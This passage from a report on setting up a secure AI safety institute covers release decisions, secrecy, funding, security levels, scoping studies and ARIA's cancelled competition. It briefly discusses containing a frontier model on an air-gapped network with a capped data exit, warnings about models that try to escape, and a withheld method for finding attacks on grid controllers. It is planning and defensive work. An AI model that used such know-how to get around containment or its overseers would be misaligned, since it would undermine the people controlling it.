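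The safety reviewer gives the search method the opposite specification, which is to push the frequency out of its safe band. The method returns a simple controller that always feeds in 30 MW. Even if demand exceeds supply by the full 20 MW, the frequency rises every second by at least

0.01 × (30 − 20) = 0.1 Hz

The frequency starts at 50 Hz and leaves the band within six seconds. The checker accepts this certificate because the proof is correct. Anyone could find this attack by hand on such a small grid, but the same method might find attacks on a real grid with thousands of parts. On 17 May, the reviewer vetoes publication of the search method and approves the rest.

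The engineer appeals, arguing that another group will probably discover the method within a year and that grid defenders could use it to find weaknesses first. The second argument is good, but the institute can help defenders without making the method public. On 31 May, the committee votes two to one to keep the method secret and offer it to the NCSC. The paper appears without it. The committee records the dissenting trustee's reasons and will reconsider the decision in twelve months, or sooner if someone else publishes a similar method.

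### Secrecy and public accountability

ARIA expected much of the host's research to stay private by default. That makes it hard for the public to judge an institute it pays for. ARIA answers to Parliament and the National Audit Office, but it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't normally cover private charities either.

The institute could lose its charitable status if it keeps its research secret. English courts have generally treated research as charitable only if the researchers intend to share the useful results. The institute can publish its proof tools, many of its world-models and most of its certificates, which may be enough. It should ask the Charity Commission whether it is before registering, because a refusal would force it to choose another legal form.

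The public can also take part in some decisions without seeing secrets. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked for ways to give people a representative say in safety specifications and acceptable risks. Residents who depend on the small grid could help decide how much blackout risk is acceptable, and what they would pay to reduce it, without access to the search method.

The institute should publish its articles, its trustees' outside interests, its funders, and the number of requests it approves and refuses in each category. It should also describe security incidents once it has fixed their causes. Someone outside the institute needs to be allowed to read the full release record, including the parts that aren't published. AISI would be a good choice, provided the contract lets it report serious problems to ministers and the Charity Commission.

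### The state and foreign partners

The government needs some influence over an institute that could affect national security, but a government majority on the board would make it hard for the institute to keep a mission of serving humanity at large. It would also discourage foreign customers, who might suspect that Britain had built a weakness into their grids.

A limited veto would be a better arrangement. The British government already holds special shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, which let it enforce limits on foreign control. The institute has no shares, but its articles could give a public body the power to block a sale or a move abroad, and make it the outsider whose consent is needed to change the appointment rules. This body would have no power to order a release or to see a customer's data. California secured a similar commitment on location. The California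 Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) includes OpenAI's promise to stay in the state.

Regulators can also put pressure on an organisation. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. The Charity Commission can investigate British charities, but it would need AISI's help to judge a dispute about model weights.

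ARIA encouraged foreign partnerships, provided they served the mission. Its early plans included joint workshops, long research visits, working groups and agreements to share information. The later version of the plans added joint funding calls. ARIA was particularly interested in countries whose citizens are exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which screens foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These countries include EU members, the United States and Japan.

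Workshops and a common certificate format carry little risk. Partners should also warn each other quickly about faulty checkers and models that try to escape. Sharing proof methods is more dangerous, so the institute should do it only with partners whose security and release procedures are as strict as its own. Some transfers may also need a British export licence, even if the institute sends the information by email.

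A partner may want a veto over releases in return for sharing its secrets. The institute could agree to this for material the partner supplied, but not for safety warnings. If a shared checker accepts a false proof, every operator that relies on it needs to know, including those in countries that neither partner trusts.

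## Paying for the institute

Good rules for the board don't help much if one funder can close the institute by declining to renew a grant. ARIA's £18 million award was for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere, equal to 20% of the award. ARIA wanted this money to pay for non-research organisational expenses and to enlarge the research budget.

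An earlier ARIA document described the £18 million as money to "kickstart" the work. The host was free to take on other projects, and applicants had to explain how they would eventually become independent of ARIA.

The matching rule shows whether anyone else believes in a project, but it gives the host little independence at first. ARIA's share of the £21.6 million is 83%, and the other funders could make their promises conditional on ARIA's award, so all the money could disappear at once. This happened in 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA that he mentioned his doubts about making any award shortly before applications closed, and the chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive soon agreed. The reason was the progress of frontier models, not any fault of the applicants.

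A grant that has already started seems safer. When ARIA later dropped another planned call, for uses of AI in physical infrastructure, it let existing projects run to their scheduled end. The institute should therefore worry more about renewal than about a sudden cut.

### What £21.6 million buys

If each of the 40 staff costs £150,000 a year, including tax and pension contributions, they will cost £12 million over two years, which leaves £9.6 million for computers, the building and security.

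*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security teams, puts the full cost of an employee at 1.43 times salary, based on US data. At that ratio, £150,000 pays for a salary of about £105,000. If the 14 people in administration, office IT and customer support cost £75,000 each, the other 26 can cost £190,000 each, or about £133,000 in salary. That salary is good for Britain, but leading AI companies offer their best researchers several times as much.

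The table converts dollars at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

| Item | Expected | Expensive case |
|---|---|---|
| 40 staff | £12.0m | £12.0m |
| 300 square metres of Red Zone | £3.0m | £6.2m |
| 48 H100 chips with servers and storage | £1.8m | £2.6m |
| Ten guards at £45,000 a year | £0.9m | £0.9m |
| One outside audit a year | £0.5m | £0.9m |
| Vetting, electricity, insurance and other costs | £0.8m | £0.8m |
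| Left for the model licence and overruns | £2.6m | −£1.8m |

The *building* is the most uncertain item. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for large SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. At $1,000 per square foot, the institute's Red Zone would cost £2.5 million, close to the £3 million assumed earlier. The expensive case comes from SamSearch's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025), a summary of a US government notice that estimates $6–8 million and two years for one facility. American builders have to use only US citizens, so British prices may differ.

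Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists single H100 cards at $25,000–35,000, and the table's figure for *computers* assumes that servers, storage and cables double that price. Sixteen chips hold the contained model, and the other 32 run simulations and train controllers. These 48 chips are enough only because the institute doesn't retrain the model. ARIA's original plan involved fine-tuning copies of a frontier model in several ways. Fully fine-tuning a model with 500 billion parameters takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8 terabytes in total, which would fill 100 H100s. The thirteen eight-chip servers needed would cost £4.0–5.6 million and use up most or all of the reserve. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need far fewer chips.

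The *audit* figures come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which estimates that a basic assessment of an AI company takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000–600,000. Audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. The paper calls these estimates very uncertain.

Ordinary data centres are a poor guide to the cost of security. The Security Industry Association (2025) reports that security budgets are about 5% of build costs. For the institute's building and computers, 5% would be £240,000, enough to pay the guards for about six months.

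SL3 is easily affordable. The rooms wouldn't need shielding and might cost £1.2 million at the lower price per square foot, and the institute could share its guards with neighbours. It would then have about £5.3 million left. SL4 is affordable if construction goes to plan and the model's supplier charges little. But Uptime Institute's *AI facility developers advised to take a methodical approach* (2026) warns that the problems behind large cost overruns at giant data centres have also affected smaller projects and retrofits. SL5 would leave the institute £7.4 million short if it adds the £10 million assumed earlier.

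Time limits the institute as much as money does. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that AI laboratories can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, and that SL5 would take at least five years with active government help. A new institute without a building or a security team would probably take longer, so it might reach SL4 only as the grant ran out.

### What a grant will pay for

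ARIA may also be unable to pay the full cost of the building and computers. Under the cost rules published by ARIA (2026), it may pay only a proportional share of the cost of an asset that will last much longer than the project. If the building lasts 20 years, ARIA's share for a two-year project is a tenth, or £0.3 million of the £3 million. If the computers last four years, its share of their cost is half, or £0.9 million. The remaining £3.6 million for the building and computers would use up all the outside money.

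But the institute needs outside money for other things too. ARIA's rules exclude the cost of setting up a new organisation, interest on loans and, unless ARIA agrees in advance, staff bonuses. Grants cover costs with no margin, so the institute can't build up savings from them. The £2.6 million left over in the table would all be ARIA's money, so the institute could spend it on a model licence but couldn't keep it in reserve.

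The rules on overheads are more generous. ARIA accepts a flat charge of 25% of labour costs and 5% of other costs without further justification. For the 26 technical staff, that comes to about £2.5 million over two years, which would pay for the 14 support staff.

ARIA might well have agreed to special terms for a secure site, since its rules allow exceptions agreed in writing. An applicant should settle any such terms before choosing a building. It should also ask other funders for unrestricted money, because an extra £1 million for any purpose could be more useful than £2 million restricted to research.

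### Six ways to fund the work

A grant from a public agency is only one option. The table compares it with five others, with a real case for each.

| Funding | Real case | Duration | Who has control | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single public grant | ARIA's cancelled award, £18m | Two years | The institute, within agreed milestones | On a fixed date |
| Philanthropy | LawZero, about $30m at launch | Up to the donors | The institute, though donors have influence | Donors stop giving |
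| Focused research organisation | Meridial, £14m | About five years | Its founders, within a narrow plan | It closes or hands over its work |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | Los Alamos, about $2.5bn a year in 2018 | Up to ten years per contract | The government | A new contractor takes over |
| Non-profit tied to an AI company | OpenAI Foundation, a stake worth about $130bn in 2025 | As long as the company does well | Whoever appoints the board | It sells its shares or the company fails |
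| International consortium | CERN, over 1bn Swiss francs a year | Decades | Member states together | Members leave one by one |

*Philanthropy* can start quickly and comes with fewer rules, but donors may give less than they promise. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015, but the non-profit eventually received about $130 million in donations. The institute should count only money with a signed agreement and a payment date.

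A *focused research organisation* is a temporary non-profit that removes one obstacle for a scientific field, usually by building a tool or a dataset. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced the first two from a British programme. Meridial is building a microscope to follow connections in living brains, and Echo Labs received £7 million to model ecosystems. The Federation of American Scientists cites a report that philanthropists committed $50 million to launch two more. These sums are close to the institute's budget, and five years is a better length than two.

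This model would suit the institute's open-source proof tools. It is less suitable for a guarded site, because grid operators will still need someone to correct their world-models after five years. Convergent Research, the non-profit that launches many of these organisations, also warns in *Get involved* that they take a lot of work to fund and run, and recommends using an existing institution if that wouldn't spoil the project.

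A *government-owned laboratory* lasts much longer. At Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, the contractor can change while the buildings, guards and most of the staff stay. Nevo recommends a similar arrangement for full-scale SL5 sites. But the institute is tiny in comparison, with a two-year budget that Los Alamos would spend in about four days. The government would also control the laboratory, so the institute's board could lose its power to refuse a release.

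A *non-profit tied to an AI company* gets the easiest access to a frontier model and to people who know how to run it, but it depends on one company for both. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the success of the business it is supposed to restrain.

An *international consortium*, such as the European physics laboratory CERN, is the hardest arrangement for any one funder to shut down. But countries can take years to agree on a site and a budget, and each may want its own researchers to see the model. For a secret facility, every new member also adds people to vet.

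The institute would probably do best to combine public money for research, philanthropic money for the building and reserves, and an ordinary contract with the model supplier. If no funder provides more than half the income, losing one will cause hardship but may not force the institute to close.

### Where the computing power comes from

The institute needs a separate plan for computing power because the cheapest sources are often the least suitable for secret work. ARIA asked applicants how they would get enough computing power without compromising their governance.

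A *public allocation* would cost the institute nothing. Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers can apply to use. But the institute would share them with other users and wouldn't control the building or the staff. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, notes that NIST's draft divides responsibility for a shared data centre among its operator, its users and the owners of the models. Public machines probably also lack protection against leaking signals, a gap that FAI found in most data centre standards. The institute could use a public machine to test its open-source proof tools, but shouldn't put the contained model on one. Allocations also expire, and the government could decline to renew them if it wanted the computers for something else.

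*Purchase* gives the institute the most control, but it isn't clearly cheaper than renting over two years. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an actual rental price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, renting a chip continuously for 15 months costs as much as buying a $30,000 card. If the server and other equipment double the purchase price, rental takes two and a half years to cost as much, which is longer than the grant lasts. The institute would buy mainly so that it could keep its own machines in its own building.

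Buying also removes the risk that rents will rise during the grant. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as companies rushed to rent chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips on offer also changed. For the group that includes the H100, the median rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

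The institute doesn't need the newest chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour. Eight B200s have enough memory for the contained model and would cost about £1.0 million to rent for two years, compared with £0.6 million for sixteen H100s. The B200s would run the model faster, but the 32 kbit/s exit would still limit how much of its work can leave the enclave.

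A *gift* from a company can be large. Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, started in 2023 with about €300 million from backers including the telecoms group Iliad, whose cloud subsidiary also provides Kyutai's computers. The institute could use donated machines once staff had tested them as carefully as purchased ones, but cloud credits would be of little use because the contained model can't leave the air-gapped network.

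The risk that a donation poses to the institute's independence depends on what work would stop if the donor withdrew its support. A company that gives the institute sixteen servers outright has little power over them afterwards, but if it lends them and can take them back with a month's notice, the release committee may hesitate to refuse the company's requests. The institute should own the machines that run the contained model and the checker, and use borrowed ones only for work that can wait.

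### Two years of money for a long-lived building

The main worry about ARIA's plan is that two years is too short for the buildings and hardware, which Thiergart and colleagues warn cannot be added at short notice. According to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*, soundproof doors and power filters alone can take up to a year to arrive. If the institute's Red Zone opens after 18 months, the £3 million spent on it will buy six months of use.

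The grant would also have ended around the time the host took on new software to maintain and new users to support, leaving it with no guaranteed income. ARIA expected the teams that wrote its proof tools to hand over maintenance to the host in August or September 2027, about four months before the funding stopped. Other teams were due to deliver products or pilots by the end of that year.

One reply is to build in stages. Nevo recommends a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, and only then full-scale construction. The institute could spend its first year in rented rooms at SL3, working with a model that anyone can download. Meanwhile it would finish the drawings and order the parts that take longest to arrive. Under older rules, ARIA could approve buying critical equipment before a grant began (ARIA, 2025). The institute would sign the building contract only after funders had promised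 another five years of support. Those five years would lower the cost of the Red Zone to about £550,000 per year of use.

Staging limits the loss if nobody renews the grant, but it doesn't secure funding for the later stages, and it delays the work that needs a closed frontier model. A funder could reasonably object that it had paid for a secure facility and received an ordinary office running an open model.

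Shared government sites are a better solution, because a tenant with two years of funding can use a building that lasts for decades. *AI Security Priorities* recommends partnerships with government laboratories that already protect nuclear secrets, and notes that successful public-private partnerships often have contracts of more than 20 years. There is also some demand for smaller shared sites. FedOps lists a request from the US intelligence director's office for shared SCIF space for companies, with up to $2 million in total across all agreements. Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play* describes Nooks, a company that rents secure space to several clients by subscription. Bryan built one of Nooks's sites, so it has an interest in praising the idea.

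These American examples show that organisations can share secure rooms, but they don't show that such rooms have enough power and cooling for AI servers. On a British government site, the institute would also depend on its landlord for entry. Its lease should guarantee access for its trustees and outside evaluators, and give the institute at least a year's notice before it has to leave.

*Licence income* could eventually replace part of the grant. Once the building is finished, the institute needs about £7.5 million a year, including £450,000 to replace old computers. At a hypothetical fee of £50,000 each, 150 customers would cover this. If better controllers cut the £3 billion annual cost of balancing Britain's grid by 1%, they would save £30 million a year, and a quarter of that would cover the institute's costs.

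But the income would come too late for the first grant, because grid operators won't pay much until a controller has worked safely in service. The institute's licensing rules also limit it to selling finished products and support. And the institute would earn more by approving releases quickly. To reduce the pressure to do so, it should keep licence fees out of the release committee's budget and out of staff pay.

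Even given these replies, a two-year grant is not enough for an SL4 site. The institute could accept such a grant for research at SL3, but it should start building only with a longer commitment or a place on a shared site. It also needs about £1.9 million of unrestricted money, equal to three months of running costs, to destroy the weights, warn its customers and close safely if nobody renews the grant.

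## Running a scoping study

A scoping study is a short, funded project that works out what a facility and its institute would need before anyone pays to build them. The example institute would use one to find out what its Red Zone would really cost and whether any supplier would license a frontier model to a new charity. The work has eight steps:

1. Write down the decision that the study must inform.
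2. List the assets and the threats to them.
3. Turn these into requirements that someone can test.
4. Compare ways to meet the requirements, including building nothing.
5. Cost each option.
6. Draft the legal documents.
7. Line up the people and the money.
8. State what would make the plan fail.

The order matters because a builder can't price a wall until someone has decided whether it has to stop intruders, sound or radio signals.

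### How ARIA paid for scoping

In August 2024 ARIA invited "very lightweight" expressions of interest in its planned non-profit. Individuals could offer to join a founding team, and AI laboratories or infrastructure companies could offer to set up an affiliate. Respondents could expect at most a reply or an introduction. ARIA meant to open a funding call later that year but didn't open it until April 2025.

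In that call, ARIA offered up to £1 million in total to at most five teams. Each would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for three and a half months. If ARIA funded five teams equally, each would get £200,000, and the phase would cost about 6% of the £18 million award that followed. Teams had four weeks to write a four-page bid. Those that missed the deadline could send three pages until mid-August, and the best would get meetings with the programme's directors but no money.

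Funded teams could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with Dalrymple and Bengio. ARIA usually refuses to pay for setting up an organisation, but here it said it might cover legal, accounting and regulatory advice on incorporation. This exception was sensible because few researchers can draft a charity's articles of association.

The teams' main product was their application for the large award, which ARIA expected to be 30–50 pages long. This saved them from writing a separate report. But teams bidding for £18 million are unlikely to say much about reasons not to spend the money, even though ARIA asked them to discuss major obstacles.

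### The nine questions

ARIA admitted that it didn't know which governance structure would be best. It gave applicants nine organisational questions, most of them with several parts. The last column lists evidence that a study could produce for each question.

| Topic | What ARIA asked | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mission | What will the mission statement be? | Decisions that the mission would forbid |
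| 2. Structure | Which legal form and board, and what stops later changes? | Draft articles |
| 3. Money | Who else will pay, and who will control the inventions? | Signed letters and licence terms |
| 4. Security | What protection does the work need, and which parts need it most? | Testable requirements with prices |
| 5. Incentives | What will keep staff and backers loyal to the mission? | Draft staff contracts and supplier terms |
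| 6. Recruitment | How will the organisation hire top researchers and a chief executive? | Conditional acceptances |
| 7. Management | Who will do what, and where? | A list of posts and a floor plan |
| 8. Benefit to the UK | How will most of the work and spending stay in Britain? | A budget split by country |
| 9. Cooperation abroad | Which foreign institutes, companies and countries will it work with? | A draft agreement on sharing safety warnings |

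Only the fourth question is mainly about security. ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for all nine questions, so a team that divided the pages equally had about four and a half for walls, networks, vetting and testing. Both 2025 calls required "world-class cybersecurity" and cited RAND's report on model weights in a footnote, but they didn't specify which attacker to defend against or which security level to meet. One team could have planned for SL3 and another for SL5, and ARIA would have struggled to compare their budgets.

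There is a case for ARIA's emphasis on governance, because a new charity can pay for an experienced security contractor but not for a board that will stand up to its own funders.

A more serious gap is that all nine questions assume the organisation should exist. One of the five technical questions came closest to challenging this, by asking applicants to predict their results while allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA stopped the competition because of that progress, just before applications closed.

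### Sharing ideas between rivals

ARIA reserved the right to share one applicant's "concept-level" governance ideas with the others, except for anything that gave a particular team its advantage, such as its recruitment plans. ARIA's *Call for proposals* (2025), the administrative form for bidders, asked them to explain any concerns about this, and ARIA would then decide case by case.

In an example with invented odds, five equally good teams each have a 20% chance of winning. One team thinks of a useful rule, such as requiring an outsider's consent before anyone changes how trustees are appointed. If it keeps the rule to itself, its chance of winning rises to 30%, which is also the chance that the winning team has the rule. If ARIA tells every team, the winner is sure to have access to the rule, but the inventor's chance of winning falls back to 20%.

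The team therefore has a reason to keep its best idea out of early discussions and reveal it only in the final application, when nobody else has time to adopt it. Paying for the first phase reduces this problem, because a funded team gets something for its ideas even if it loses, but it doesn't help applicants who enter the second phase without a grant. A funder could also set a date for sharing ideas and give credit in the scoring to whichever team proposed an idea first, though ARIA's call did neither.

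Teams were also free to publish their answers to all nine questions, including the one on security. They could safely publish their goals and most of their tests, but should keep floor plans, suppliers' names and known weaknesses in a restricted annex.

### The teams and their results

ARIA hasn't clearly identified the teams it funded. Its ARIA project page lists 22 theory projects with their leaders, but describes the first phase only as funding "up to 5 teams". The best clues are in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), which lists two three-month awards under the Safeguarded AI programme in July 2025:

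- £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre, an industrial research centre in Coventry
- £106,750 to a company called Recursive Safeguarding Ltd

The awards' dates and lengths fit the first phase, although ARIA doesn't state there which call they came from. If both teams were in the first phase, they had about 12 and 11 weeks from award to the 1 October deadline, instead of the planned 15. The same document records a £25,594 research payment in September to Conjecture, a London AI company, but doesn't link it to any programme.

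Public money paid for several designs of an institute like this one, but none of the teams appears to have published its proposal, so later groups can't learn from them. A funder can prevent this by withholding part of each grant until the team delivers a public version of its proposal, whatever happens to the competition.

ARIA did fund related work elsewhere in the programme. Its projects on AI and society include one by Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, on how organisations that develop advanced AI could use AI in their own governance.

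### Workshops, calls for information and interviews

Requirements can also be gathered through a single joint effort instead of competing teams. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes one such effort, with about 50 people in two tracks. The executive track, which includes laboratories, chip suppliers and officials, looks for obstacles and ways to remove them. The technical track has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

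The task force began by bringing these people together. Its next steps were to define the threat, find the gap between current security and SL5, and build prototypes to close it. The gap analysis is the part most worth copying. In a workshop, for instance, a chipmaker's engineers can explain whether the memory protection required by the SL5 draft would need a software update or a new generation of chips. A small team working alone might not know this, and could base its whole plan on a chip that isn't on the market.

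The participants also have their own interests. A laboratory may resist a requirement it would have to pay for, and a supplier may favour one that only its product meets. The task force chose its security level in advance, so a small institute can't use its method to decide whether it needs SL5.

In a call for information, a government publishes questions and anyone may answer, as in the UK's 2026 call on secure AI infrastructure. This costs officials little and can reach companies they have never heard of. But nobody pays the respondents, so those with something to sell have the most reason to reply. Officials also have to write the questions before they hear any answers. The method works well for finding out which products exist and when others will be ready, but less well for discovering that the buyer has misunderstood the problem.

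Interviews suit a scoping study because each answer can change the next question. ARIA reports that a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then used the findings to choose where AI with safety guarantees would be most useful. If each interview takes half a day including the notes, 80 would take 40 of the 140 working days that two people have in 14 weeks, so the institute should plan for about 20.

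### A 14-week plan for the example institute

Suppose the institute has two full-time staff and £200,000 for its study. At £150,000 a year each, the staff cost £81,000, which leaves £119,000 for lawyers, a building surveyor and outside security testers. A grant of £106,750 would leave only about £26,000, which might pay for the lawyers or the surveyor but probably not both.

| Weeks | Work | Deliverable |
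|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the decision with the funder; write to model suppliers, government and other funders | One signed page that names the decision, its date and who will make it |
| 2–3 | Interview 20 people; rate the assets and choose the attackers | A table of ratings, with any disagreements |
| 4–5 | Write the requirements | Twelve requirements, each with a test and a pass mark |
| 6–7 | Hold a one-day workshop; compare options | A comparison of four options |
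| 8–9 | Collect quotations; build a trial version of the data cap | A budget with expected and expensive cases; the trial's results |
| 10–11 | Work with lawyers | Draft articles, model licence and release rules |
| 12 | Follow up with recruits and funders | Letters with amounts, conditions and expiry dates |
| 13 | Set the failure conditions; have outsiders attack the plan | A list of conditions; the outsiders' report |
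| 14 | Finish the study | A full report for the funder and a public version |

The team sends the letters in week 1, although the answers aren't due until week 12, because it can't make a supplier or a government department reply faster.

The decision should be narrow enough to have an answer, such as "Should the funder pay for an SL4 site from 2027, and where?" For each later topic, the team asks which finding would change that decision, and drops the topic if none would.

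*Requirements* come from the ratings. Seven assets and three kinds of harm give 21 ratings, and each of the 12 that the institute scored at 2 or 3 gets a requirement. For tampering with world-models, it could read, "Nobody can change an approved world-model alone." To test this once the system exists, an outside tester gets one engineer's account and five days to change the battery's limit from 20 MW to 2 MW. The system passes if the file stays the same and the security team receives an alert within an hour of the first attempt. A state would spend far longer than five days, so the tester is given an account instead of having to steal one.

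A study can also test some ideas before anyone builds the site. An ordinary serial link running at 38,400 bits a second uses two of every ten bits to mark where each byte begins and ends, so it carries 30.7 kbit/s of data, just under the institute's 32 kbit/s limit. Two engineers could connect a pair of computers this way in a day, then ask researchers to work through the link for a week and record their complaints. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA has teams work in eight-week cycles, with a separate partner attacking each verified system. A 14-week study has time for only one such cycle.

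The four *options* could be rented rooms at SL3 with an open model, the institute's own SL4 building, SL4 space on a shared government site, and no new site, with a few researchers working at the supplier's premises instead. Including the last option allows the study to conclude that no new site is needed.

*Costing* should concentrate on the items that could change the study's conclusion. The institute's expected and expensive budgets differ by £4.4 million, and the building accounts for £3.2 million of that. A second quotation from a builder would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of audit fees. If everything else costs what the institute expects, its reserve runs out when the Red Zone reaches £5.6 million, or about £18,700 per square metre. At that price, nothing would be left for the model licence.

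The legal documents can stay as drafts until the funder decides, so that nobody has to wind up an unwanted charity. But during the study, the team should ask the Charity Commission its question about secret research.

Finding people and money took up a lot of the time in ARIA's scoping study. One or two people had to raise £3.6 million in matching money, about £240,000 for each week of the first phase, while also designing a secure institute. ARIA also wanted letters from prospective employees, ideally with a conditional promise to join.

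Conditional promises can depend on each other. The supplier may want to see a funded building before it licenses a model, the funder may want to see a licence first, and the security chief may not leave their current job until both are settled. The team should write each condition next to its promise, check for circular dependencies, and ask one party to commit first. The funder is usually the best choice, because it can release a small part of the grant early.

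Each *failure condition* needs a number or a date, and a named person who checks it. The institute's list could include these:

- No supplier has agreed in principle to license a closed model by week 12.
- The lowest building quotation is above £5.6 million.
- A model that anyone can download solves 90% of the proof problems that the closed model solves.
- The government won't sponsor vetting for the 12 most sensitive posts, and the supplier won't license the model without it.

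The third condition would have helped ARIA. When it dropped its plans for applications in physical infrastructure, ARIA explained that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A team that writes down such an assumption at the start, along with a way to test it, can check it every month.

### Common faults

A scoping study should state the threat behind a security level and the cost of meeting it, both of which are easy to leave out. A funder can't judge whether the security is worth the money from "The site will meet SL4" alone. The study could instead say, "The site should stop a year-long operation by 100 specialists with $10 million. Over two years, it costs £2.7 million more than a site that stops only criminal gangs and industrial spies." The funder can then ask whether such an operation is likely and whether stopping it is worth the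 extra cost.

Another mistake is to specify equipment in a requirement. "Install shielded racks" rules out a shielded room, which may be cheaper, and a site could install the racks and still leak signals through a badly fitted door. The requirement should state the maximum signal strength allowed at the fence and leave the choice of equipment to the comparison of options.

Prices and AI models' abilities also change during the study, so the team should date every price quotation and every result from a model, and repeat the most important ones in week 13.

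The people who write the study usually hope to run the institute, and this conflict of interest is the hardest fault to avoid. ARIA's first phase had this problem built in, because its grants were for teams preparing to bid for the larger award. The example institute should set aside part of its budget for someone with no stake in the result, whose only task is to make the best case against building. At an assumed £1,000 a day, ten days of an experienced engineer's time would cost £10,000, or 5% of the study's budget.

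## Judging the study and deciding whether to build

Once the study is finished, the funder can pay for the site, pay for something smaller, or stop. ARIA published detailed plans for how it would make this choice for its £18 million award, but it ended the competition before using them.

### How ARIA planned to choose

Under the June 2025 call, ARIA's staff would first check that each bid followed the required format and was in scope. They would also verify the applicants' identities and look for national security risks and conflicts of interest. ARIA asked bidders on its form about import, export and security restrictions, so a team that relied on an American model should have mentioned it there.

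Bids that passed these checks faced four criteria:

- Technical ability: a credible research plan, and a team with the record to carry it out and recruit others
- Organisational design: the legal form, finances, governance and security, plus promises of the £3.6 million in outside money
- Motivation: deep knowledge of the problem and commitment to the mission
- Benefit to the UK: a clear social and economic case

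ARIA planned to interview a shortlist in November and announce the winner in December.

A bid could run to 50 pages, with up to 10 for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. The summary, the list of obstacles and the description of the team also counted towards the 50, so no bid could use both allowances in full.

ARIA gave organisation four times as many pages as research, but its review rules put more emphasis on research. ARIA required at least two technical reviewers besides the programme director, Dalrymple, and asked them to assess only the technical parts. Everyone would discuss governance at a later meeting, but the rules didn't require anyone there to have run a charity or protected secret information. For the first-phase grants, worth perhaps £200,000 each, ARIA required at least three expert reviewers besides the director, compared with at least two for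 the £18 million award.

The reviewers couldn't pass or reject a bid. Dalrymple would recommend a winner and defend the choice at a selection meeting, and the chief executive would approve it. This arrangement is quick and suits an agency that wants to take risks. But teams with first-phase grants could have had three hours or more of Dalrymple's advice, so he might have been judging plans he had helped to shape.

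ARIA didn't intend to add up or average the scores. It expected proposals to "spike", meaning that they would be excellent in some respects and weaker in others. That works for a portfolio of research projects, where a few can fail, but a funder of a single guarded site should set a minimum for each criterion. A bid that scores 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of ten on the four criteria has a higher average than one that scores 7 on each, but if the 2 is for organisational design, nobody should give that team a frontier model.

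In its April call, ARIA warned that it might "fund zero teams" if it wasn't confident enough in any of them. Other funders should do the same. Otherwise, reviewers compare the bids only with each other, and the best one wins even if all of them are bad. ARIA's current cybersecurity call similarly allows it to make no awards in a given review cycle.

### Why ARIA stopped

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the 1 October 2025 deadline. By then, Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody. He told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He was responding to a trend over four or five models.

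The winning team would have adapted copies of a frontier model to write world-models, reason from them consistently, verify that plans were safe, and train controllers. Dalrymple now expected many of these abilities to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

For software, later evidence supports him. ARIA's 2026 call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. By comparison, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. A year after the cancellation, Anthropic went much further, using a general model to produce proofs for 123 libraries.

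The forecast is less certain for power grids than for programs, because people have to discover a grid's rules instead of writing them. A model that is good at proofs may still leave out the energy stored in the battery. In the revised thesis for ARIA, Ammann also accepts that an ordinary proof of stability may not be achievable when a neural network controls the grid, and proposes training a second network to act as the certificate.

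### What the cancellation tested

ARIA judged the value of a dedicated research team but stopped before the review began, so nobody compared an SL3 plan with an SL5 plan or asked whether a proposed board could resist its supplier.

The cancellation shows how quickly a technical assumption can become outdated. The deadline was only 14 weeks after the call opened, and most of the trend that Dalrymple described was already visible at the opening. The call asked bidders to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do. ARIA could have run those measurements itself in the spring and repeated them each month. It might then have stopped before teams without a first-phase grant spent their summer writing up to 50 pages for nothing.

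Given the forecast, stopping late was still much better than continuing. ARIA had set aside at most £1 million for the first phase, and by stopping it avoided spending £18 million on work it no longer thought necessary.

### Where the programme went

ARIA moved the £18 million to its open-source proof tools. According to Ammann's thesis, it also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In ARIA's original plan, a gatekeeper was a set of AI capabilities, with a formal world-model and specification, that would limit the risks of other AI agents. The programme was meant to persuade governments that powerful AI should reach the public only through gatekeepers. A demonstration site is less useful if few governments are ready to follow its example.

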